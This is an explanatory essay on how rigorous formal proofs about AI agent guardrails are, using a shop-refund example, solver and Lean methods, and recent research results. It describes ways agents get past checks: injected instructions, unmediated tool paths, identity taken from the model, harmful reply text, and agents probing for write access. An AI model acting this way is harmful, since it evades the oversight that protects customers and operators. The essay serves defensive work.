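# How Rigorous Must Proofs About AI Agent Guardrails Be?

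## What is a proof about an agent guardrail?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a task by calling tools that read or change something outside it, such as a database, a mailbox or a payment service. Each tool call is a structured message that names one tool and gives its arguments. Models sometimes make calls they shouldn't, either by mistake or because an attacker has planted instructions in text they read, so engineers add guardrails. A guardrail is a mechanism outside the agent's reasoning that checks its inputs, outputs or tool calls and can block them.

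Some guardrails now come with mathematical proofs. A guardrail proof is an argument that, under stated assumptions, every action the guardrail allows satisfies a set of rules written in formal logic. These proofs differ greatly in what they establish and what they assume, so a shop or hospital learns little about its agent from the word "proved" alone.

Guardrails with proofs usually check an agent's tool calls before they run because, as AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains, a language model can affect the outside world only through other software that acts on its output. Operating-system engineers call such a checkpoint a reference monitor, a design much older than language models. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of a US government security control, requires a reference monitor to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to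 analyse and test.

### One refund

Suppose an online shop's agent is allowed to refund an order only if the customer owns the order, the customer has confirmed the refund, and the shop has not refunded the order before.

The setting comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents that serve simulated customers of a retailer and an airline. In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle that cost $54.04. The return tool takes an order number, a list of items and a payment method for the refund. Those arguments don't show whose order it is, whether Davis agreed, or what happened to the order last week, so a guardrail has to get that information from somewhere else.

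The retailer's rules are a page of ordinary English, which *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reprints. The agent must establish who the customer is, refuse requests about anyone else's account, and obtain an explicit yes before it changes the database. A text like this is a policy: the rules people want an agent to follow, as they state them in ordinary language. The formal policy is the part that someone has written in logic, so that a computer can decide whether an action satisfies it. For the refund rule it might be

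$$\text{Permitted}(c, r) \iff \text{Owns}(c, r) \,\land\, \text{Confirmed}(c, r) \,\land\, \neg\,\text{RefundedBefore}(r)$$

where $c$ is the customer and $r$ the refund request, which includes the order number.

The formula is short because the difficulty lies in its three predicates. Suppose the agent sends the refund, the payment service times out, and the agent tries again. If RefundedBefore means "the records show a successful refund", the second attempt goes through and Davis may receive $108.08. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guardrail with proofs, avoids this by recording a reservation before the tool runs. This makes a single-use action unavailable from then on, even while its outcome is unknown. Similarly, in *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), an attempt uses up its permission whether or not the tool succeeds. The drawback is that a customer whose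 first refund did fail presumably needs a human clerk.

The term "confirmed" needs the same care. In the design by Sankar and colleagues, each confirmation covers one action with its exact arguments and can be used only once. Approval to refund the bottle therefore cannot authorise a refund for an office chair.

The rule also constrains how the agent reaches a result, so checking only the result would miss some violations. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can leave the database in the right final state and still have broken the policy, because it never asked the customer.

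### Why the proofs concern rules

A second language model could guard the refund by reading the conversation and judging whether the refund looks legitimate, or an ordinary program could look up the owner, the confirmation and the order's history, and apply the formula. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls the first a neural guardrail and the second a symbolic guardrail. A neural guardrail generalises from examples, so its builders can measure how often it errs but cannot deduce that it will never approve a second refund. A symbolic guardrail follows explicit rules, so its builders can deduce facts about its behaviour from those rules.

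Better models reduce violations. When Hong and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the agent on a successor to τ-bench, the share of runs that broke a security or safety requirement fell from 52% to 20%. Newer models may well do better. But a shop that wants to rule out double refunds needs a guarantee, which a falling error rate does not provide.

A neural network is also a mathematical function, so in principle one can prove things about it. But finding a property to prove is hard, because no formula picks out the conversations in which a customer has really said yes. A symbolic guardrail doesn't remove this difficulty. Something must still turn Davis's words into a record of consent, and Sankar and colleagues explicitly leave that step out of their proof. The problem is much smaller if the customer confirms with a button on a trusted screen rather than in free conversation.

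Language models can also help write the rules by translating ordinary language into logic, which is called autoformalization. The translation can contain errors. If a person reviews the translated rules and then keeps them unchanged, the guardrail that runs on them is still symbolic, and proofs about its behaviour still apply. However, those proofs are about the rules as written, including any mistranslation the reviewer missed.

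### The general form of the theorem

The core is a statement about a program. Write $a$ for a proposed tool call, $o$ for the facts the guardrail receives about the outside world, and $H$ for its record of earlier calls and confirmations. The guardrail is a function $D$ that returns allow or deny, and $\varphi$ is the formal policy. Then

$$\text{for all } a, o, H:\quad D(a, o, H) = \text{allow} \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi(a, o, H).$$

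Testing cannot establish the "for all" in the statement, which covers every refund request anyone could make, including combinations that no tester would think to try.

On its own, though, it doesn't protect any money. The facts in $o$ could be false, or the agent could have another route to the payment service. Three assumptions connect the program to the shop:

1. The adapter reports facts truly. The adapter is the code that tells the guardrail the facts about the outside world on which it decides.
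2. Mediation is complete, meaning that every consequential action passes through the guardrail and runs only if the guardrail allows it.
3. The trusted base works. This is everything else that must work correctly for the proof to hold in practice but that nobody has proved.

If all three hold, every executed call satisfies the formal policy. By complete mediation, the guardrail must have allowed any refund that the shop's systems carried out. Because the trusted base works, the program that allowed the refund behaved like the function $D$ in the proof. By the core statement, the policy held for the facts the guardrail received. Because the adapter was accurate, those facts were true, so Davis owned the order, had confirmed, and had received no earlier refund.

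Only one step in that chain is a theorem about code. The others are claims about how a system was built and installed, and they need a different kind of evidence. Sankar and colleagues make their guarantee conditional on such claims.

### The parts, on the refund

**The adapter.** The guardrail's own record $H$ covers only what the agent did. If a human clerk refunded Davis by telephone yesterday, that refund is not in $H$, and the adapter must fetch that fact from the order database. The source of each fact matters equally. In a discount rule that AWS uses as an example, the customer's membership tier comes from a login token, which the model cannot alter, while the order quantity comes from the model's own tool call. In the refund rule, the customer's identity has to come from the login. If it came from the tool call, the agent could satisfy the ownership condition by naming whoever owns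 the order.

Missing facts are a less obvious danger. The third condition is a negation, so if the order database is down and a lookup returns nothing, a carelessly written program will proceed as if no earlier refund exists. Sankar and colleagues therefore let a call through only if every relevant check has also run without error.

**Complete mediation.** Suppose the agent has a second tool that issues store credit, or one that runs arbitrary database commands. Either could give Davis her money twice without calling the refund tool. Builders can miss such paths in their own systems. *Governed MCP* (2026), a paper on a guardrail inside an operating system, withdraws an earlier claim of 100% mediation and discloses six paths with no check on them.

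Shivakumar and colleagues list what their own system's trusted base includes: the code that translates policies, the code that carries data to and from the proved core, the compiler, and the tools themselves, which must work as described. If the refund tool has a bug and credits the wrong order, the money goes to the wrong person even though the guardrail was right to approve the request.

The theorem's conclusion concerns the formal policy $\varphi$, even if $\varphi$ misstates the intended policy. AWS's documentation page *Understanding Cedar policies* contains an example. The requirement in English limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the rule in code tests whether the amount is less than 500. A refund of exactly $500 therefore satisfies the policy and fails the formal policy. This error makes the guardrail slightly too strict. An error in the other direction would allow refunds that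 the policy forbids, and a proof about the coded rule would be equally valid in both cases.

Omissions from a policy are worse than slips. Shivakumar and colleagues note that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its policy. The refund rule above, for example, sets no limit on the amount. If the shop's tool accepts an amount as an argument, a dishonest customer who owns the order can confirm a refund of $5,404 for a $54.04 bottle and still meet all three conditions.

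Now suppose that the agent never calls a tool. It tells Davis, falsely, that her order is too old to return, or it asks her to type her full card number into the chat. The formal policy governs tool calls, and none has occurred, so the theorem's conclusion remains true even though Davis loses money. Sankar and colleagues found such harms in their experiments. In all 289 simulated attacks that succeeded against their guardrail, the guardrail had admitted no call that changed anything. The harm came from the text of the reply, for example a misstated bill or a request for card details under a false pretext.

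The theorem also does not rule out refusing Davis a refund she is entitled to. It guarantees only that every allowed call satisfies the policy, which is trivially true of a guardrail that denies every call. Shivakumar and colleagues prove separately that useful work still gets through.

The same caution applies to the agent as a whole. In describing a design of this type for its business customers, Oracle says that checking actions against formal policies does not prove that the model or the overall system is correct.

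### Three questions inside the word "rigorous"

Three hypothetical shops each have a proof about their agent's guardrail. The first has a computer-checked proof that its guardrail allows only refunds with a positive amount. The second has two pages of careful handwritten argument that its guardrail enforces ownership, confirmation and the ban on repeats. The third has a computer-checked proof of all three conditions, but its adapter takes the customer's identity from the model's tool call. We can't say which shop has been most rigorous, because the word "rigorous" covers three separate questions.

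Proofs differ in the strength of the property they establish. The first shop's proof is secure but establishes very little. Kathleen Fisher, who led a programme on hack-resistant military systems at the US defence research agency DARPA, described the range in a December 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*. The easiest proofs are type checks, which show, for instance, that a program never tries to add a number to a function. The hardest establish full functional correctness, meaning that the code does exactly what its specification requires. Fisher considers all of these useful, and thinks the choice depends on how much effort a given guarantee deserves.

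The third shop's proof assumes too much. Its theorem is true, but its assumption about the adapter is false, so an agent can defeat the guardrail by supplying the wrong customer's name.

Proofs differ in how they are checked. Confidence in a handwritten proof depends on how carefully people have read it. An SMT solver, such as Z3, is a program that either finds values satisfying a logical formula or shows that none exist. It can search for a refund that the guardrail allows and the policy forbids. If it shows that there is none, the core statement is proved, provided that the solver itself is sound. In a machine-checked proof, such as one written in the proof assistant Lean, a small checking program has verified every step. However, Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of an unfinished step, so Sankar and colleagues run a script that rejects any theorem that depends on a "sorry" or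 a nonstandard axiom.

"Proof" also has an unrelated meaning in this field. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) concerns cryptographic evidence that a declared guardrail ran when an agent produced a response. This evidence could reassure a customer who does not trust the shop's account, but it does not show whether the guardrail's rules were any good.

### What "good enough" means

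Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property. Byron Cook, a vice president and distinguished scientist at Amazon, has spent a decade applying proofs to its cloud. In the same interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he explained that assurance never reaches 100% and that "you're only ever raising assurance". A proof that a program is correct typically assumes that the processor is correct. The processor can be proved correct too, but then the proof depends on assumptions about physics.

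Fisher replied that some assumptions are perfectly comfortable. Everyone assumes that the air in a room will not all rush into one corner and suffocate them, though physics permits it. Fisher also argued that total security isn't even desirable, because the owner of a house that nobody could break into would have to buy a new house after losing the keys.

Both points seem right, but the comparison with air makes the assumptions behind most agent guardrails look safer than they are. It is far safer to assume that the gas laws will hold this afternoon than that our adapter has no bugs. Cook himself thinks the hardest part by far is getting the specification right, which for the shop means writing a refund rule that captures what it actually wants. A reader of a guardrail proof therefore has to ask how likely each assumption is to fail and what happens if it does.

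Residual risk is the risk left once all safeguards are in place. A guardrail proof is good enough when this risk is acceptable to the people who bear it, for a stated use and at a stated date.

The use matters because the same theorem can apply where very different sums are at stake. A shop may tolerate an occasional duplicate refund for a water bottle. If it copies the guardrail to an agent that pays suppliers, the proof is unchanged, but one duplicate payment could cost more than a year of duplicate bottle refunds. The date matters because the shop will add tools and change its database, and attackers will improve, while the proof will still describe the original system.

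The people who bear the risk often did not choose the safeguard. Hong and colleagues observe that individuals may accept some risk from an assistant they adopt for themselves, whereas the risks of an agent that acts for a company fall mainly on the company that operates it. In the refund example, the shop pays for duplicates, but Davis bears the loss if her money goes to a stranger's gift card, and she had no say in which assumptions the shop accepted.

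## What degrees of rigour lie between a test and a full proof?

Engineers have roughly six ways to check a guardrail such as the shop's refund rule. In rising order of rigour, they are example tests, statistical bounds, bounded model checking, solver proofs about the formal policy, machine-checked proofs of the program that applies the policy, and proofs that reach the compiled code. Each step up either covers more cases or removes something from the trusted base. The order is only rough, because engineers can use a powerful method to prove a trivial property. Most shops would combine several methods.

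### Tests and samples

An example test runs the guardrail on one chosen case and compares its answer with the correct one. The shop might request the refund for Mei Davis's $54.04 bottle twice and check that the guardrail blocks the second request. The shop has to assume that the cases it didn't try behave like the ones it did. When that assumption fails, the cause is usually a combination of events nobody thought of, such as a second request that arrives while the payment service is still processing the first.

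Google's open-source returns agent is designed on the assumption that an attacker might manipulate or compromise it, so it has checks outside the model. Help Net Security fairly calls the project a test in its headline, *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*. A successful demonstration is good evidence about the staged attack but much weaker evidence about other attacks.

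Tests become less informative when a language model writes the policy and can see the tests. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), which announces a tool for proving things about policies, warns that a model may overfit its policy to the existing tests. Suppose the shop has two tests of the ownership condition, one in which Davis asks for a refund on her own order and one in which she asks for a refund on a stranger's. The rule "allow the refund if the order belongs to Davis" passes both tests, but it also lets the stranger refund Davis's order.

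A statistical bound uses a random sample of requests to estimate how high the overall error rate could be. If 3,000 requests drawn at random from the shop's traffic contain no wrongful approval, the true rate is probably below one in a thousand. The bound also covers ordinary requests that nobody sampled, but it assumes that future requests will resemble the sample. They won't if a dishonest customer finds a request that is wrongly approved and sends it every day.

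A correct bound may also be too loose to be useful. In Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, a Czech report on a new AWS product, an AWS representative named Bice calculates that if an airline's agent makes 100,000 booking changes a day, a one per cent error rate could strand 1,000 passengers a day.

### Every case up to a limit

In bounded model checking, a program examines every possible case up to some size. For the refund guardrail, it might try every sequence of up to eight tool calls, including the odd orderings that human testers tend to miss. Relying on this method means assuming that any bug will show up in a small case.

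That is often a reasonable bet, but it can fail. Suppose a programmer saves memory by storing only the ten most recent refunds. Davis's refund drops off the list after ten later ones, and the guardrail then lets her have it again. The shortest sequence that exposes this bug contains twelve refunds, so a check of every sequence of up to eleven refunds misses it.

Google's tool uses bounded checking for nested data, such as lists that contain other lists. The user sets how deep the analysis goes, which limits the computation required. Anyone who relies on a result about such data therefore needs to know the chosen depth.

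### A solver proof in full

An SMT solver can work without the limit because it reasons about formulas rather than checking cases one at a time. Google's tool uses the solver Z3 to check conditions written in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for writing rules. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, uses such rules.

Google's simplest example is about ports, the numbers that identify services on a networked computer. An engineer writes a guardrail in the belief that every request arrives either on a low port, up to 80, or on a high port, above 1024. If $p$ is the port, the belief is

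$$p > 1024 \;\lor\; p \le 80.$$

The engineer wants to know whether this holds for every $p$. The solver looks for a $p$ that makes it false, so the tool gives it the negation. An "or" statement is false only when both of its parts are false, which gives

$$\neg\,(p > 1024 \,\lor\, p \le 80) \iff p \le 1024 \,\land\, p > 80.$$

The number 81 satisfies both conditions on the right, so the tool reports a violation and prints 81 as the counterexample, meaning an input for which the belief is false. Any of the 944 whole numbers from 81 to 1024 would have served, including 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic. A guardrail with one rule for low ports and another for high ports would therefore have no rule for an ordinary visit to a secure website. Depending on how the guardrail treats traffic its rules don't mention, it would either block the visit or let the traffic through unchecked.

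Now suppose the engineer replaces 1024 with 80. The negation becomes

$$p \le 80 \,\land\, p > 80,$$

which no number satisfies. The solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, and that result is the proof: since no counterexample exists, the statement holds for every whole number.

In Google's account of the example, the prose describes the low range as "under 80", but the formula also allows port 80. The solver uses only the formula, so it cannot detect this small mismatch.

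The same method works on refunds. Suppose customers can confirm a refund either with a button on the screen or by telephone, and leave aside the ban on repeats. A programmer writes

$$\text{Owns} \,\land\, \text{Button} \,\lor\, \text{Phone}.$$

CEL, like most programming languages, groups "and" before "or", so the computer reads this as (Owns and Button) or Phone. The shop gives the solver this condition together with the negation of Owns. The solver finds an assignment that satisfies both, with Owns false and Phone true. In other words, a stranger who confirms by telephone can collect the refund on Davis's bottle. The programmer then adds parentheses, and the query becomes

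$$\text{Owns} \,\land\, (\text{Button} \lor \text{Phone}) \,\land\, \neg\,\text{Owns}.$$

The formula requires Owns to be both true and false, so it is unsatisfiable, and the guardrail never refunds an order to someone who doesn't own it. Google demonstrates the same mistake with a rule that should open ports 80 and 443 only in production. Without the parentheses, the rule opens port 443 everywhere.

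Someone still has to choose the property to check. In a longer example from Google, the property is that the policy always refuses unapproved requests from non-administrators. The policy's first condition is flawed because it admits privileged software into production before any check for approval. The solver finds this flaw only because the author wrote the property down.

The tool can also return "Inconclusive" when a possible violation depends on a custom function that the solver has no definition for. In the refund rule, Owns would probably be such a function, since the shop's own code looks up the owner in a database. Google wants to spare engineers false alarms, so an inconclusive result does not stop the automated checks that run before a release. That default is convenient for most software but seems wrong for a guardrail, because a shop that lets inconclusive results through has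 neither a proof nor a counterexample.

A successful solver proof covers every input to the formal policy. It assumes that the tool translated the policy into logic faithfully, that the solver is sound, and that the software that applies the policy in production interprets it the same way.

### Comparing old and new permissions

Policies change often when an agent works for hours and keeps asking for more access. Watson (2026) applies solvers to this problem in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*. The post is about OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, which are isolated environments with limited access to everything else. NVIDIA describes a supervisor program that runs outside the agent and checks each sandbox's outgoing requests, and a separate policy prover that uses logic to establish which permissions a policy grants.

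A solver can compare two policies by searching for an action that the new one allows and the old one does not:

$$\exists x:\quad \text{New}(x) \,\land\, \neg\,\text{Old}(x).$$

If the solver finds such an $x$, then $x$ is a power that the change would add. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the old policy contains the new one, so the change gives the agent no new powers.

*feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness prover* (zredlined, 2026), a June 2026 draft of this check for OpenShell's prover, describes each action by the program making the request, the destination host and port, the connection type, the method (for instance, whether the request reads or writes) and the path on the server. Suppose the shop's agent can read orders and asks for permission to look up refund statuses. The proposed rule allows any method on any path that begins with "/orders/". The solver might return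 a write request to "/orders/1234/refund" as its example of a new action. A tired human reviewer could easily approve the rule because it is one line long and looks like a rule about orders.

Under some rules, OpenShell inspects each web request and can tell reading from writing. Other rules allow a raw connection to a host and port, which can carry any traffic. Replacing "may read orders" with "may connect to the orders server" therefore permits much more, even though the rule is shorter. The draft treats a raw connection as including every inspected action on the same host and port, but never the reverse. It also gives a change from inspected to raw access a high risk score.

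The scores are needed because a useful change almost always adds permissions. The draft proves what a change would add and then scores the addition. One exact permission scores low, wildcards score higher, and a high score can trigger a review. But an agent could also collect many low-scoring permissions one at a time. To prevent this, a second query replaces the old policy in the formula with a maximum that the security team has approved, and the combined result of the agent's changes has to stay within it.

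Both comparisons are relative, so if the old policy already let the agent refund other people's orders, a new policy that does the same passes the containment check. The comparison also covers only the features that the draft can express in logic. In June these did not include deny rules, limits on query parameters, or controls on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The draft does not approve policies that use such features, which is safe but sends many ordinary policies back to a person. The prover is also a program, and its translation of policies into logic could contain mistakes. It was checked with 64 tests, so confidence in its proofs depends partly on testing, a less rigorous method.

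NVIDIA has also tested OpenShell against hostile agents. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports an experiment in which agents spent about nine hours in total trying to gain write access to a protected code repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access, but OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect. This is a good argument for putting a mechanical check behind a model's judgement. It is weaker evidence for the prover, because the report doesn't attribute the rejection to it, and a simple format check might also stop a malformed proposal.

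### Proofs about the program

Even if the policy is right, a bug in the program that applies it can still cause a second payment to Davis. Greenlight, the AWS product that Bice was presenting, illustrates this gap between checking a policy and applying it. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), Greenlight uses automated reasoning to flag conflicting rules and find routes to resources outside an agent's approved access. Companies can then deploy the approved rules to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox from AWS.

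That reasoning is about the rules, but AWS used other methods to check the code of Strands Box, which routes an agent's shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints. In Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), Marc Brooker of AWS explains that this design requires a lot of complicated trusted code. The team wrote it in Rust and invested in testing and fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of generated input to find failures. Brooker concedes that "bugs could mean bypassed policy". Some actions also bypass the policy by design. If a user grants the agent direct access to a file, the operating system limits that access, but reads and writes never reach the policy engine. A correct proof that the policy forbids the agent to read that file would therefore not stop the agent from reading it.

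A machine-checked proof of the program closes part of this gap. The engineer writes the guardrail in a proof assistant such as Lean and proves that the program itself, not just the policy, allows only permitted calls. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* ranks proof assistants as the most powerful and trustworthy tools in formal methods and notes that people have used them to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems.

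The usual technique for a program that runs indefinitely is induction. To show that the shop never approves two refunds for one order, the engineer first proves that no order ever appears twice in the guardrail's record. An empty record has no duplicates. If the record has no duplicates before a call, it has none after the call, because the program adds an order only when it is absent. The record therefore has no duplicates after any number of calls. The engineer must also prove that every approved refund enters the record and stays there. The programmer's ten-item list would fail this step because it deletes old refunds. The engineer would discover the bug by being unable to finish the proof, without having to guess that it takes twelve refunds to appear.

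Solvers can also carry out steps like these if someone supplies the right property, so the two methods overlap. Which program the proof describes matters more. If the shop proves a Lean version correct but runs a faster version in another language, the proof covers only the Lean version. The two versions may agree at first but differ after a programmer updates one of them.

### Proofs that reach the compiled code

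A compiler translates source code into the machine instructions that a processor runs, and compilers have bugs. When optimizing the refund program for speed, a compiler could wrongly remove the check for earlier refunds as redundant. The shop would then pay a refund twice, even though the source code and its proof were correct.

In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Kathleen Fisher gives CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, as an example of a remedy. Its developers used a proof assistant to show that the assembly code it produces, a readable form of machine instructions, means the same as the C code it receives. The two theorems can then be combined. If the C program allows only permitted refunds, and the assembly code behaves like the C program, the assembly code also allows only permitted refunds.

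CompCert's theorem is about faithful translation, so if a C program mistakenly refunds strangers, the compiled assembly code will too. Most proofs about current guardrails don't extend to the machine code. Shivakumar and colleagues, for example, list the compiler among the components their guardrail's proof trusts. Even a proof that reaches the machine code still depends on the shop's assumptions about its adapter and complete mediation.

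### How much a proof establishes

The six methods differ in how many cases they cover and how far down into the system they reach. Fisher's range, from type checking to full functional correctness, separately measures how strong the property is.

Type checking is at the easy end. Fisher points out that anyone who has compiled a Java program has used a formal method, because the compiler checks types automatically. That check covers every run, as long as the programmer doesn't override the type system. In the refund program, it could guarantee that the amount is a number, but it would not rule out a refund of $5,404.

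Memory safety is more useful against attackers. It guarantees that a program uses each part of the computer's memory only as intended, so an attacker can't overwrite the guardrail's record of past refunds by sending an oversized message. Java and JavaScript provide it, but C does not. Rust provides it except in sections that programmers mark as unsafe, so most of Strands Box's code has a weak proof as well as tests.

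CompCert is at the most rigorous end, with a proof of full functional correctness. Fisher says such proofs take PhD-level skill and huge effort.

Proofs about guardrails rarely need to go that far. In the same interview, Byron Cook of Amazon argues against trying to prove everything about a system. Cook would rather choose a few properties that must always hold, such as the system never writing passwords to its logs, and let programmers do the rest as they like. This approach suits the refund guardrail because the shop cares a great deal that nobody receives two refunds but hardly minds in what order the guardrail looks things up.

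### Three scales instead of one

In 2024 a group of AI researchers proposed a framework called guaranteed safe AI, which separates these issues more cleanly. It has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

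The framework grades each component on its own scale. The scale for world models runs from no explicit model, through learned simulators that nobody can inspect and then causal models that human experts have audited, to models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. The scale for specifications runs from none to one that captures everything people want in every situation. The verifier's scale runs from no quantitative guarantee, through various kinds of testing, to proof.

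A refund guardrail with a Lean proof scores very differently on its verifier, specification and world model. The verifier scores close to the top. The specification is exact but narrow, since it sets three conditions on a single tool and doesn't cover what the agent writes to Davis in the chat. The world model scores close to the bottom. The theorem holds for any facts the adapter might report, but only because its conclusion isn't about the world. It relates an approval to a set of reported facts and doesn't describe what the payment service does next.

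OpenShell's prover has a similar profile. Its verifier is a solver, and its specification is that the agent should gain no unapproved access. Its model of the world maps hosts, ports and paths, but leaves out what a server does with the requests it receives. A second language model that reads the conversation and judges each refund has almost the opposite profile. It provides no proof, but it might detect that the agent is asking Davis for her card number.

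A high grade on one scale can't make up for a low grade on another, because the guarantee needs all three components. AWS accepts this about its own product, Greenlight. Bice told Computertrends that Greenlight's proofs apply only to the policies and the system that a company has specified and modelled, and that each company has to decide for itself which outcomes matter.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. A wrongful refund requires a mistake in the rule, in the facts or in the program, so

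$$P(\text{wrongful refund}) \;\le\; P(\text{bad rule}) + P(\text{false facts}) + P(\text{program error}).$$

Suppose the first two probabilities are each one in a thousand on a typical request, and the program errs once in a million requests. The bound is then 2.001 in a thousand. A perfect proof of the program, down to the machine code, would lower it to 2 in a thousand, while halving the adapter's errors would lower it to about 1.5.

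Attackers make the imbalance worse because they don't send typical requests. An attacker who finds a way to make the adapter report the wrong owner will use it every time, so the second probability is close to one for those requests.

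## What have proofs about agent guardrails shown so far?

Between October 2025 and November 2026, at least five research teams published guardrails with a formal guarantee. In the teams' experiments, all five guardrails blocked nearly everything their rules forbade. But the guarantees differ a lot, and in some of the experiments the proof contributed less to the result than readers might assume from the headline number. LEANGUARD, which reserves a refund before paying it, has the most complete proof about its own decision program. Sankar and colleagues, who built it, also reported in detail where it failed.

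### How LEANGUARD decides

A LEANGUARD policy contains up to three kinds of rule. A permit puts an action in an authorised class, for example "the agent may issue refunds". A requirement adds a condition that must also hold, such as the customer's confirmation. A forbid blocks an action outright.

Write $c$ for everything the guardrail knows when it decides: the proposed call, the adapter's facts and the record of earlier events. Let $\mathcal{P}$, $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{F}$ be the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to $c$. Then

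$$D(c) = \text{allow} \iff \bigvee_{p \in \mathcal{P}} p(c) \;\land\; \bigwedge_{r \in \mathcal{R}} r(c) \;\land\; \bigwedge_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \neg f(c) \;\land\; \text{ErrorFree}(c).$$

LEANGUARD allows an action only if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no forbid holds, and every relevant check ran without an error. The last condition guards against missing facts, so if the order database is down, LEANGUARD denies the refund.

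If the shop forgets to write a permit for a new tool, LEANGUARD blocks the tool, because the formula's "or" over an empty list is false. But if the shop forgets to require confirmation for refunds, LEANGUARD lets unconfirmed refunds through, because an "and" over an empty list is true.

LEANGUARD has three operators for conditions that depend on earlier events, which the current state of the database may not show. PREVIOUS means that something held at the preceding relevant event, ONCE means that it happened at some earlier point, and SINCE means that one condition has held continuously since some other event. The shop could require that the agent has ONCE read the status of the order it wants to refund, or that the payment method has stayed the same SINCE Davis confirmed. Policy authors can limit each operator to a time window, or to events that concern the same customer, conversation or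 order. Without the limit to the same order, the agent could satisfy a rule about Davis's order by reading the status of someone else's.

### What the theorem establishes

A program that evaluates such rules can have bugs, so Sankar and colleagues compared it with an independent definition of what the rules mean. They took the definition from LeanLTL, a Lean library for linear temporal logic, a standard logic for statements about sequences of events. Its operators, such as "next", "eventually" and "until", usually run forward in time, so the team listed the guardrail's history from newest to oldest. Moving forward along the list means going back in time, so PREVIOUS becomes "next", ONCE becomes "eventually" and SINCE becomes "until".

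They then proved in Lean that for every history, the program returns true exactly when the history satisfies the LeanLTL version of the rule. They proved this first for single temporal formulas, then for combinations of permits, requirements and forbids, and finally for the whole admission decision, including its error condition. The soundness theorem is that whenever LEANGUARD allows a call, the call satisfies the formula above as LeanLTL interprets it. Lean checks these proofs when the shop builds the policy, so the guardrail doesn't need to construct a proof for each refund.

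The theorem rules out bugs in the interpreter, such as a SINCE operator that silently ignores its time window. It holds for every policy the language can express, including one that permits everything, so it isn't evidence that a particular policy is sensible.

Sankar and colleagues also proved that every call admitted by one of their policy templates uses a tool whose effects someone has reviewed, has a valid grant of authority for each of those effects, and carries an unused confirmation if it needs one. This result about the policy's content is closer to what a shop owner would want to know.

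### Customer-service tasks

The main trial used τ²-bench, the successor to the benchmark that Davis comes from. It has 278 tasks in retail, airline and telecom customer service. A language-model assistant drafted Lean rules from the benchmark's English policies, and the researchers corrected them by hand. The final 45 rules, written in 583 lines of Lean, applied to 43 tools and covered only the requirements that a check on tool calls can enforce.

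Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, attempted each task once under each of three conditions: with no guardrail, with LEANGUARD giving only a refusal, and with LEANGUARD giving feedback that names the broken rule and suggests a remedy. These models are small, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often the best current agents err.

Without a guardrail, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 episodes. The true number may be higher because the researchers found these violations by replaying transcripts and couldn't check consent that way. With LEANGUARD, the agents executed no forbidden calls. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the design guarantees this result, because the guardrail only dispatches calls that it has allowed. The result mostly confirms that the unproved code connected to the decision program worked in these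 runs.

LEANGUARD blocked 1,702 calls across its two conditions, but this is not a count of harms prevented. In 534 of them, the agent called a tool that its policy has no permit for, usually one on the customer's own phone. Unguarded agents also made hundreds of invalid calls, none of which took effect. The 338 blocked attempts to change something without the customer's confirmation are more worrying.

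Task success fell from 72.7% without a guardrail to 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with feedback. The 1.8-point drop with feedback could be due to chance ($p = 0.21$). With feedback, success rose slightly in airline and telecom tasks but fell from 73.9% to 66.0% in retail, the domain that matters most for our shop. A repeat with one model and four runs per task found a larger retail drop, from 86.9% to 75.0%. Part of the reason may be a rule that lets the agent modify each order only once, which is stricter than the benchmark's own policy. The rule stopped 158 calls.

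Sankar and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether the executed calls had broken the benchmark's English policy. It flagged 9.7% of unguarded episodes and 6.5% of those with LEANGUARD and feedback. All the calls in the second group satisfied the Lean policy, so the researchers examined why those episodes had been flagged. Some flags were mistakes. For instance, the model flagged 18 activations of phone roaming although the guardrail had reliable data showing that the line was abroad. Other flags concerned requirements that nobody had formalised, such as a limit on cumulative data top-ups.

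A few episodes involved false evidence of consent. The experiment used a separate model call to simulate a trusted confirmation screen, and in one kind of error this call recorded an approval without the customer's limit on the payment. This is an example of the adapter assumption failing, because the decision program processed the record correctly but the record did not match what the customer had approved.

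### What happens after a refusal

The feedback was useful because models often respond to a bare refusal by trying the same call again. It cut blocked calls from 983 to 719. With feedback, the agent later met the missing requirement and carried out 48 of the denied actions, up from 34, but this was still only 9.1% of them.

LEANGUARD can also search for a small correction and prove that the policy would allow it. For example, if the agent tries to refund a purchase to the wrong card, the search might find the original payment method. Sankar and colleagues tested this after the fact on 252 refusals caused by wrong argument values. The search found a provably allowed correction for 88 of them, in a median of two milliseconds. Of those 88 corrections, 64 redirected a refund to the original payment method.

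However, an action can satisfy every rule and still not be what the customer wanted, such as a refund to the original card when the customer wanted a replacement bottle. The agents never received these corrections, so nobody yet knows how much they would help.

### Attacks on a read-only agent

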